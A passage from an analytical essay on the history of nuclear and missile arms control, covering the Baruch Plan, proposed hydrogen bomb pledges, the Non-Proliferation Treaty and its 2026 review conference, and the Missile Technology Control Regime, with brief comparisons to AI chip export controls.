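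But the Acheson-Lilienthal report, whose terms Baruch later made harsher, had the same flaw. It too had the United States give up its bombs last, and it set no date for ending their production. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in it, though they never had to accept or reject it.

There is more direct evidence that Stalin meant to have a bomb whatever anyone offered. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, examines Stalin's cables from late 1946. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked to add inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal because the Americans were attacking it for leaving out international control. Stalin agreed within two days.

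This may not have been a real concession. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Stalin had a veto, and a scientific adviser had warned in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. Holloway thinks the Soviet government wanted a respectable alternative to the Baruch Plan and may not have considered an agreement possible or even desirable. Looking back forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

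Gromyko gave his account long after the events, and nobody tested Stalin with a better offer. The timing of the crash programme also complicates the explanation. Stalin sped up the work after Hiroshima, so his determination to build the bomb was partly a response to the American lead.

Secrecy about uranium did more damage in Washington than in Moscow. Groves believed that the United States and its allies could monopolize the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that they already controlled 97 per cent of its output. He kept this effort secret, so officials who relied on his forecast that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb could not examine the reasoning behind it. Many of them thought the American lead was safe and saw little hurry to give it up in negotiations.

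Secrecy did not stop the Soviets from learning about the bomb either. Rosenthal and Stern, excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, note that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project during the war, and that Hiroshima revealed the greatest secret, that a bomb could work. Groves himself backed the publication of a semi-technical account of the project in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

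American domestic politics shaped the offer. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and conservative opinion, and soon regretted it. A spy scandal early in 1946 had turned the public towards military control of atomic energy. The scientists who might have argued for a better plan spent much of that year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme. Some officials supported talks mainly so they could blame Moscow when the talks failed, and by the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda. A president with a free hand might have made a more generous offer, but Stalin would still have had to agree to it.

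Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They think saving the plan would have taken a much larger change than clearer policymaking, such as Stalin's death in 1945, a Soviet Union content with junior status, or two powers equal in both nuclear and conventional strength. They acknowledge relying mostly on American sources, but the cables that Holloway describes point to the same conclusion.

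Of the four explanations, Soviet determination to build a bomb has the strongest evidence. But American policy also contributed to the failure, since the United States never stopped making bombs and, according to OSTI, never considered concessions on the plan's overall design. The plan's unequal terms gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, and a less determined leader would probably have refused them too.

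This conclusion applies only to a complete ban. A reviewer of McGeorge Bundy's later history in The New York Review of Books points out that nobody seriously considered a smaller deal, in which the Soviets could build some bombs and both sides would accept limits on numbers and use. Coe and Vaynman argue that a cap takes less monitoring than a complete ban, which suggests that such a deal had better prospects. Stalin might have refused it too, but it would not have required him to give up the bomb.

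### The hydrogen bomb that nobody had tested

The next chance for control came before either the United States or the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb. This weapon uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and it can be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. In October 1949, a month after Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test, the members of an advisory committee chaired by Oppenheimer all hoped that the world could avoid developing it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because any country building the bomb would need to test it, and other countries would very probably detect the test.

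Fermi and Rabi's idea avoided most of the problems that had defeated the Baruch Plan. Neither side would have had to open its territory or disarm first, and neither had a working hydrogen bomb to give up. McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the world may have missed a great opportunity by ignoring it. He found no record that anyone had asked Fermi or Rabi to explain it, and no sign that it reached Truman. In January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for seven minutes. He asked "Can the Russians do it?", was told that they could, and ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

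Vannevar Bush revived the idea in 1952, as a member of a State Department panel on disarmament chaired by Oppenheimer. According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), he suggested on 6 May, only as an illustration, that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. The Americans would then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviets kept their word. John Ferguson, a State Department planner, objected that a deal without inspection would undercut the American position that verification had to come before any disarmament.

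Bush also told the meeting that the American ability to bomb the Soviet heartland might shrink faster than the Soviet ability to bomb the United States. He therefore had the motive that a leader with a fading advantage has in the shifting-power argument.

The panel then recommended postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test, planned for 1 November. Its members argued that a successful test would show the Soviets that the weapon was possible and push them to hurry. They also thought the United States could safely wait, because it had so many more atomic bombs. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, replied that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it, and that tests might not always be detectable from a distance. He also hoped that getting the hydrogen bomb first might frighten them into a disarmament agreement. In October Acheson, by then secretary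 of state, and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal, and Lovett even suggested destroying the papers. The test went ahead on schedule.

Historians disagree about how much was lost. Bundy thought the best moment was 1949 and that by 1952 the programme had too much technical success and political support to be stopped. He had a stake in the story as the panel's former secretary, but he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. Holloway thinks it unlikely that Stalin would have, since the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was following its own determined course. Barton Bernstein, who has written the closest study of the 1952 proposal, has little doubt that Truman would have rejected it if it had reached him.

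The main disagreement is over whether a mutual promise to hold back was worth trying. Herbert York, a physicist who helped to run the American weapons programme, compared the later tests on both sides. He concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the first Soviet thermonuclear test, in August 1953, they would have had time to match it, and that their far larger stock of atomic bombs would have protected them meanwhile. If York is right, a mutual promise would have done the United States little harm even if Stalin had broken it. Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought that no president could have survived politically if he had held back alone and the Soviets had then appeared to break through. A mutual pledge would have given a president some cover, though perhaps not enough in Washington in 1952.

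### What this means for the timing claim

Neither attempt produced international controls, so both are consistent with the claim that controls arrive only after the leading states are ahead. But the reasons they failed matter more than the number of failures. People foresaw the danger and proposed controls in 1944 and 1949, each time before anyone had tested the weapon. The hydrogen bomb proposal would have been the most promising kind of preventive limit, easy to check from a distance and equal for both sides. The Americans never put it to Moscow, so it would not appear even on a list of failed negotiations.

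The American lead made agreement harder each time. Groves's forecast suggested that the monopoly of 1946 would last too long to be worth giving up, and Nitze expected a new lead to help the United States get a better agreement later. The lead could also have made restraint safer, as the panel argued, but the officials who made the decisions disagreed. The partial test ban of 1963 relied on the remote detection that Fermi and Rabi had in mind, but by then both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs.

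## Why did the Non-Proliferation Treaty come in 1968, and whom did it favour?

The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested atomic bombs by August 1949, and only Britain joined them in the next ten years. Their lead alone did not produce a treaty against the spread of the bomb in the early 1950s. The treaty came in 1968, and in the meantime both countries helped others get closer to a weapon.

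### Reactors for everyone, and a quarrel over inspections

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share civilian technology through a new international agency, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. Delegates from twelve countries met in Washington in February 1956 to negotiate the statute of this agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957. It had to promote nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted its help to military use, but its inspectors could go only where a state had agreed to let them.

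Shortly before the Washington talks, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, told colleagues in a memorandum that the American priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" other countries' weapons programmes (quoted by the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich in Maddux and Macdonald, *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017). Atoms for Peace probably worked partly against that aim. Carl Robichaud, who runs grants on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that it helped countries acquire plants capable of making bomb fuel.

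Nuclear testing was the other early target. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt in 1954, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions but could not reliably tell small ones from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send teams to inspect suspicious sites. Talks on a complete ban eventually narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. By the winter of 1962–63 Khrushchev was offering two or three, and the Americans had come down from about twenty to seven. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had already told his side that three would be enough, and he felt cheated when Washington asked for more.

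Five visits would have been halfway between the two sides' positions, but the governments also disagreed about how an inspection would work. Kennedy doubted that the Senate would accept fewer than seven, while Khrushchev still feared spying. In July 1963 they set underground tests aside and agreed within two weeks to ban all other tests.

The partial test ban did little to constrain the superpowers. After 1963 both carried out more tests than before, nearly all of them underground. A newcomer who joined would also have to test underground, which is harder and more expensive. France and China, which were still developing their weapons, refused to sign. But more than a hundred other states did sign, and they gained too, because most of the fallout that had frightened their citizens stopped.

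### From sharing weapons to forbidding them

The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came from Ireland, which had none. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised it at the United Nations in 1958, and in 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for such an agreement.

Both superpowers had plans to share nuclear weapons with their allies at the time. The Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb in 1957 and withdrew the offer in 1959. The United States stationed nuclear weapons with its European allies, and by 1960 a congressional committee found that American control over some of them had become dangerously weak. Washington then proposed a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries.

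In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. According to Robichaud, Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara also thought the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five, which would let many more states build one.

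China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Scheinman (2021) writes that the test so alarmed the Johnson administration that it turned from talks about sharing weapons with NATO to talks about a global treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* says the test surprised both superpowers. That is hard to reconcile with McNamara's list, which included China. The test more likely mattered because it showed that the forecast was coming true.

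Moscow mainly wanted to keep the bomb away from West Germany, so the proposed NATO fleet was an obstacle to a treaty. Once Washington dropped the fleet, the two governments could agree on the wording of Article I, which covers transfers, and in August 1967 they presented identical drafts. These had no article on disarmament and would have bound members permanently. Mexico, Italy and other states without nuclear weapons pressed for changes. The treaty that opened for signature in July 1968 had a disarmament article and an initial term of 25 years.

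| Article | What it requires or permits | On whom it falls |
|---|---|---|
| I | No transfer of nuclear weapons, or of control over them, to anyone; no help to other states in making them | Nuclear-weapon states |
| II | No receiving, making or acquiring of nuclear weapons | All other members |
| III | Inspection by the IAEA | All other members |
| IV | A right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to share its technology | All members, chiefly exporters |
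| VI | Negotiation in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm | All members, with no deadline |
| IX | Nuclear-weapon status only for states that had exploded a device before 1967 | Every later arrival |

Article I was a concession by the superpowers, because it barred them from giving nuclear weapons to their allies. The United States could still keep its own bombs on allied soil, since it retained control of them. Article IV is broad enough to cover plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, so a state can come very close to a bomb without breaking the treaty.

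Article IX is an example of grandfathering, which means letting those who already have something keep it when a rule forbids it to others. China qualified because it had tested a device 26 months before the cutoff. In October 1964 Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic programme, claimed that India could explode a device within 18 months. He was probably too optimistic, but if he had been right and the government had agreed, India would have qualified too. A state that missed the cutoff can join as a nuclear power only if the members amend the treaty. Any amendment needs the consent of every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the treaty, so the legal advantage of those states is locked in.

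### A cartel with willing members

Scholars have usually explained the treaty in one of two ways. Some describe a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everybody else. Others see a grand bargain, in which states without the bomb gave up the option to build it in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that each explanation is incomplete without the other.

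They argue that most non-nuclear states would rather nobody in their region had the bomb than everybody did, so these states will give it up if they can trust their neighbours to do the same. A few states want the bomb whatever others do, and unless somebody stops them, the rest lose their reason to hold back. Stopping them takes threats, sanctions or the withdrawal of protection, all of which have drawbacks for the enforcer.

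Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty states could build a bomb, that coercing one takes 4 units of effort, and that each superpower would put in up to 10 units to prevent further spread. Coercing three states would take 12 units, which neither superpower would put in alone, but each would gladly put in half. Coercing all twenty would take 80, and even half of that would be far too much. The superpowers can therefore enforce the rules only because most states comply willingly, which they do because they expect enforcement.

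The superpowers also have to trust each other up to a point. If the United States kept the bomb from its allies while the Soviet Union gave it to its own, the United States would fall behind. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments agreed in private, sometimes disguised the agreement, and left certain other states worse off.

They date the change to the superpowers' experience with newly armed allies. They think Washington and Moscow could have pushed through a treaty in the 1950s, but each still hoped to gain by letting selected clients have the bomb. Then France used its new independence to make trouble in NATO, and China fell out with the Soviet Union. Both superpowers concluded that an ally with a bomb was less useful than they had thought.

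To support this, Coe and Vaynman trace the private understandings in the treaty negotiations and compile data on how the superpowers reacted when a state refused to join or broke the rules. They find that both superpowers pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty and responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and that neither offered help or reassurance to states seeking the bomb. This pattern held in August 1977, when the Soviet Union told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a test site in the Kalahari Desert. Both governments put pressure on South Africa, which did not test.

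Other episodes fit less well. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, cites Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy towards India. In 1967 and 1968 India's criticism of the draft treaty irritated Moscow, which feared that West Germany would copy it. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious tension. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed the treaty, and Moscow held back from criticism, partly because a nuclear India might help to balance China.

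The Americans made exceptions too. They failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from developing a nuclear weapons capability, then made private deals in which these governments agreed not to test a bomb or announce that they had one. Nuti reviews work by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, who regard such deals as a continuation of nonproliferation policy by other means. Nuti thinks the deals show that both superpowers enforced the rules when nothing more urgent was at stake. His reading explains the Soviet reversal over India better than theirs does. It allows that the superpowers may have colluded, but either could stop when a client mattered enough.

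### What changed in the 1960s

France and China, two of the five states that had the bomb in 1968, refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, so the treaty was not a joint effort by all five to keep others out. The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote it, had both had the bomb for almost twenty years. Their lead over everyone else had been larger in 1950 than it was in 1968, so the lead alone does not explain why the treaty came when it did.

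Nuti attributes the change to mutual vulnerability. While Soviet weapons could hardly reach American cities, Washington could station missiles in Europe, and even let allies share control of them, at little risk to itself. Once the Soviet Union could strike back, any bomb in allied hands might draw the United States into a nuclear war. The Berlin and Cuban crises made both governments aware of this danger. On this account, the French quarrels within NATO and the Chinese split with Moscow were influential but secondary, and the superpowers wanted to stop the spread partly because they wanted to stabilise Europe.

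It is hard to choose between this explanation and Coe and Vaynman's because Soviet missiles, the Cuban crisis, French defiance and the Chinese bomb all arrived within about five years. The Soviet record on India suggests that Moscow cared more about Germany than about proliferation in general. The United States turned towards a global treaty soon after the Chinese test, which suggests that it was motivated by fear of further spread, though vulnerability explains why that fear had grown so much stronger.

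Either way, the claim that the superpowers' lead caused the treaty holds only in a modified form. Having the bomb enabled them to write such a treaty, but they wanted one because their advantage over other states was shrinking, as McNamara had forecast, and because they could no longer protect themselves from each other. The argument about shifting power predicts the first motive. The Irish resolution also shows that weaker states wanted a rule before the leaders did, and the leaders delayed it for several years because they hoped to gain from selective sharing.

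### Did the treaty stop anyone?

States without the bomb had their own reasons to sign. In 1967, a year before the superpowers finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from the region. Mexico did not need a superpower to persuade it that it was safer if Brazil had no bomb. If most members thought this way, the Non-Proliferation Treaty benefited both them and the leading states, and they were willing to accept its unequal terms in return.

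Sceptics argue that states join the treaty because they don't want a bomb, so membership reflects their preferences and changes nothing. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why this is difficult to test. A government that never wanted the bomb and a government that gave it up under pressure look the same on a list of members, and both will say they never wanted it. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

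Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

Matching can account only for factors that researchers can measure, and governments hide the one that matters most here, how much they want the bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be very strong to reverse their result. Even so, CSIS concludes that the question may have no statistical answer. Few countries have built a bomb, and historians disagree about when several secret programmes began, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a finding.

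Individual cases give clearer evidence that the inspections have an effect. No country has built a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006. Iraq came close. In 1991 investigators found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The agency then began to look for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones, and about 140 states have since accepted stricter inspections. The agency still largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

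Other pressures also limited proliferation. Bell (2023) credits American coercion and persuasion with ending the programmes of West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan, three of which depended on the United States for their defence. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier, and thinks the norm it helped to establish may have mattered most. The treaty probably reduced proliferation, but nobody can say by how much, and the alliances might have achieved much of that reduction without it.

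This success is evidence both for and against the claim that the terms favoured the leading states. The better the treaty worked, the longer it preserved the advantage of the five nuclear powers, but the more it helped countries whose neighbours stayed unarmed. The clear losers were the states that wanted a bomb and had no ally to protect them.

### India refuses

India was the most important state that refused to sign. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, China had the bomb two years later, and India could not get the security guarantees it wanted from the nuclear powers. Its diplomats argued that a fair treaty would stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons as well as stop other states from building their first. In May 1974, India exploded a device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosive.

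The exporters responded by agreeing on stricter rules. They drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and seven of them, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary guidelines for nuclear exports. France took part although it had not joined the treaty. Countries that bought nuclear technology were not included, and many complained that the new limits took back part of what Article IV had promised them.

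The Suppliers Group resembles a cartel more closely than the treaty does. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that competition among suppliers largely determines how fast nuclear weapons spread. When suppliers act together, fewer countries can get what a weapons programme needs, but cooperation is harder when great powers compete for customers. Both the timing and the terms of the group fit the claim that controls arrive only after the leading states are ahead. It formed after a country outside the leading group had shown that it could use civilian imports to build a bomb, and its rules were written by countries that already had the technology.

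Robichaud draws a more hopeful lesson for AI from the same history and argues that rules that start out weak can become stronger after a warning. That is true of the nuclear rules, though the governments that strengthened the export controls were limiting what other countries could obtain.

After India tested again in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to its prime minister, published an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He asked why deterrence should not keep the peace for India if it does so for Western countries. His charge is hard to answer as a description of the treaty's legal categories, which distinguish China's bomb from India's only by date. But well over a hundred countries without nuclear weapons had chosen to join by then, many of them as poor as India and with the same colonial past, so the charge is weaker as a description of who objected.

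The Nuclear Suppliers Group also relaxed its rules for India once the country became useful. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the group exempted India from the requirement that buyers place all their nuclear facilities under inspection. India kept its weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear trade. Pakistan, which like India stayed out of the treaty and tested nuclear weapons in 1998, got no such exemption.

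### Permanent from 1995

In 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, its members had to decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or permanently. This was the non-nuclear states' best opportunity to demand more, because with a short extension they could later have threatened to let the treaty lapse. They agreed to make it permanent in return for a stronger review process, a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and a commitment to finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996.

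Diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because all 44 named states must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The ban came after the leaders among the five recognised nuclear powers had finished most of the testing they needed, and India gave this as one reason for rejecting it.

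The nuclear powers' combined arsenal has also shrunk. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended, and the world total is now around 12,000. This counts against the idea that the five nuclear powers gave up nothing, although most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

The collusion theory has difficulty explaining the 1995 decision, because one of the two superpowers no longer existed. China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War. CSIS infers that something besides superpower collusion must hold the treaty together. The obvious candidate is the preference for neighbours without nuclear weapons, which was part of Coe and Vaynman's theory from the start. Their theory does not settle who would bear the burden of enforcing the treaty when there is only one superpower,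 or three that distrust each other.

### The bargain in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe its main limits for another year, though without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he apparently never replied formally, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington wants a new agreement instead. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in the Russian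 state outlet Sputnik, but this fell well short of a limit on arsenals.

The Americans want China included in the talks. At the treaty's review conference in New York that spring, a Chinese official answered that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others, and that China had no interest in such talks. China is still building up its forces, so a cap agreed now could keep it in third place. The bargaining theories predict that a rising state will refuse such a deal, because it does better to wait.

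The conference ended on 22 May without a consensus document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the final deadlock to a paragraph saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on the paragraph, but Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. The Americans replied that Iran was a habitual violator that had denied inspectors access and enriched uranium to levels with no civilian use.

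Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a single regional dispute and thinks review conferences should not focus on such disputes. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers for resisting serious discussion of disarmament.

The drafts support Chatham House's account. By the time Iran and the United States reached their impasse, the five had worked together to remove most of the specific commitments that would have bound them. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or shrank between the first draft and the fourth revision, including the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states that expand or modernise their arsenals, a successor to New START, and the principle that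 extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. A settlement over Iran would have saved the document without restoring those passages.

So the nuclear powers could still act together to protect their position, even while accusing one another of secret tests and reckless build-ups. They cooperate less on enforcement. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, says Russia and China now undermine sanctions they once supported. If Coe and Vaynman are right, this is the more dangerous change, because willing members will keep complying only while they expect somebody to stop the others from getting nuclear weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear powers after the conference that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain if the five did not keep theirs.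 The next review conference is in 2031.

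## What did the missile export regime of 1987 protect?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was adding rules to a treaty that many of its customers had signed, but no such treaty covered missiles. On 16 April 1987 Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), shared guidelines on what they would refuse to sell. The countries whose purchases worried them took no part in the talks.

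Germany had fired ballistic missiles at London in 1944, and the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental one in 1957, so the regime came decades after the technology. Nonproliferation regimes always come after the technology they control, so this does little to support the claim that controls arrive only after the leading states are ahead. It is harder to say why seven governments acted in the 1980s and whom their rules favoured.

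### What the seven agreed not to sell

The controls are strictest for rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres. The negotiators expected a new nuclear state's first warhead to weigh at least 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometres was about the shortest range that would matter in a region as compact as the Middle East. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) reports that the Canadian government also thought 300 kilometres was a convenient line for export officials to apply.

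A missile can fly farther with a lighter payload, and this caused a long argument with China. China's M-11 missile carried 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres, just short of the 300-kilometre limit. The Americans objected that with a lighter warhead it could fly more than 300 kilometres and still carry more than 500 kilograms. China accepted that interpretation in 1994.

| | Category I | Category II |
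|---|---|---|
| Items | Complete rockets and drones above the threshold, their stages, engines and guidance sets, and the factories that make them | Propellants, materials, instruments and other parts, most with civilian uses, and some smaller complete systems |
| Rule | A "strong presumption" of denial, and no sale of factories at all | Each government decides case by case |

Under a presumption of denial, a government should expect to refuse a sale and may approve one only on "rare occasions", with binding promises from the buyer's government. Satellite launchers are also in Category I. According to the MTCR's website, the guidelines are not meant to impede space programmes that could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction, but launcher technology is "virtually identical" to missile technology. In practice, very few launchers clearly meet that condition. The United States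 needed about 18 months to persuade its partners to control launchers.

No member can veto another's exports, and the regime has no inspectors or penalties of its own. The guidelines don't limit what members build for themselves, so Britain, France and the United States could keep improving their nuclear missiles.

### Alarm in the 1970s

South Korea tested a ballistic missile in 1978. Iraq tried to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India launched a satellite rocket in July 1980, and a West German firm tested a rocket in Libya in 1981. Ozga thinks these events alarmed Washington most. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) adds Israel and Taiwan to the countries that worried American officials, and notes that all of them were also pursuing nuclear programmes, some with suspected military aims. These countries relied on imported parts, many sold as civilian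 goods. In 1980 the American arms control agency admitted that a buyer could acquire American missile technology component by component under ordinary commercial licences.

In November 1982 President Reagan ordered his officials to work out controls with the other suppliers. The seven governments agreed on the substance in 1985 and began to apply the controls before announcing them.

This history counts against the simple claim that a technological lead causes international controls. The American lead was larger in 1972 than in 1987, yet in 1972 Washington restricted exports of launcher technology on its own. It looked for partners once it saw that several countries were buying what they needed to build missiles, and that refusing to sell would not stop them if Europe sold instead. Its motive was alarm at the spread of missiles. The lead still mattered, because a supplier can withhold only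 what others cannot easily make.

A rule among sellers, like today's export controls on AI chips, avoids the main difficulty in the shifting-power argument because it doesn't need the consent of a rising state that would refuse the leader's terms. It also avoids the transparency-security trade-off, since nobody has to let inspectors in. The sellers only have to trust each other not to make the sales that others refuse, and Bowen writes that the common guidelines were meant to stop any of the seven gaining a commercial advantage. Vann Van Diepen, who led American work on the regime for many years, argues in a foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995) that such informal groups are now much more likely than treaties.

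The regime began without the Soviet Union, which dominated the trade in complete missiles in the 1970s and 1980s. American officials said it was simpler to agree with close allies first and ask Moscow later. Bowen thinks they expected Moscow to be hostile because it earned money and influence from the sales. In March 1988, less than a year after the regime was announced, news broke that China had sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres.

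The choice of weapon is better evidence for the claim about terms. An American official explained in 1987 that missiles offered far greater speed and surprise than aircraft, which is a sound military reason for treating them separately. The official also said that comparable controls on aircraft were not feasible, because countries had traded them for decades and sales were worth tens of billions of dollars a year. China sold missiles, while the United States and its allies sold aircraft that could carry the same warheads. A Chinese vice foreign minister said in 1995 that limiting one without the other was "clearly a double standard".

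Canada proposed a more equal alternative, a treaty banning all ballistic missiles with ranges between 300 and 5,500 kilometres. In 1995 the members reportedly agreed not to pursue a global ban. Bowen doubts the nuclear powers would have supported one, and notes that most of China's missiles fell within that range.

### The engines India wanted

India's space agency, ISRO, wanted to put heavy communications satellites into high orbits and needed a cryogenic engine to do it. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and get more out of each kilogram of fuel than other chemical rockets. They are a poor choice for modern missiles because the fuel has to stay extremely cold, so it can't be stored in a weapon kept ready to fire.

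France offered India the technology in October 1989 and argued that the guidelines allowed it. The United States protested and threatened sanctions. In June 1990 the Soviet Union promised to follow the guidelines. Five months later its space officials agreed to sell ISRO both the engines and the technology to produce them, under a contract that Russia later inherited.

Russian and Indian officials said the engines had no military use and asked for an international inspection. The United States did not agree to one, but sent its own team to Russia. On 11 May 1992 it imposed two-year sanctions on ISRO and on Glavkosmos, the Russian seller, and said that all the regime's members considered the sale inconsistent with the guidelines. Congress had required such penalties in a 1990 law, but exempted exports approved by another member government, so the law affected countries outside the regime most.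 In July France told India that it could not have launcher technology unless it joined the regime.

The Americans then offered Russia entry to the commercial satellite launch market and a part in the international space station if it changed the deal, and Russia wanted these more than the Indian contract. In 1993 it agreed to deliver the engines without the production technology. To get this agreement, Washington opened the launch market to a strong competitor. Security therefore seems to have come first, at least in this case, although critics had said that the regime existed to shield the rich countries' space industries. Bowen also cites reports that Russia kept transferring technology after its promise, and that 60 to 80 per cent of the planned transfers took place.

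India's new rocket first launched in 2001 with a Russian engine. India's own version of the engine failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, about twenty years after the settlement. The embargo very likely caused some delay, though nobody can say how much. It cannot account for all of that time, because these engines are hard to build even with help.

The delay mainly affected satellites. Withholding the cryogenic engine did not prevent India from building long-range missiles. In April 2012, before its home-built engine had worked, India tested a solid-fuel missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres. The embargo may well have slowed the missile programme by withholding other parts, and Bowen believed in 1997 that the programme would have progressed much further without it.

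The regime did cause resentment. U. R. Rao, the chairman of ISRO, called it "blatantly discriminatory" and predicted that the sanctions "may actually help India" by strengthening national resolve. The members of Congress who had written the American sanctions law complained in August 1992 that officials were refusing exports that had no missile use. A. P. J. Kalam, who ran India's missile programme, had already said in February 1991 that one of the programme's aims was to combat the regime. But India started the programme in 1983, four years before the regime began, so resentment did not create it, though it may have strengthened it.

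India promised in 2008 to follow the guidelines and applied to join in 2015. Every member has to agree, so Italy was able to block the application that October, but India entered in June 2016 and kept its missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) suggests that membership can make a country's existing long-range missiles look legitimate, and that this may have influenced India's decision. The members had reason to admit India because it was turning from a buyer into a seller and could have undermined the rules from outside.

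### What newcomers had to give up

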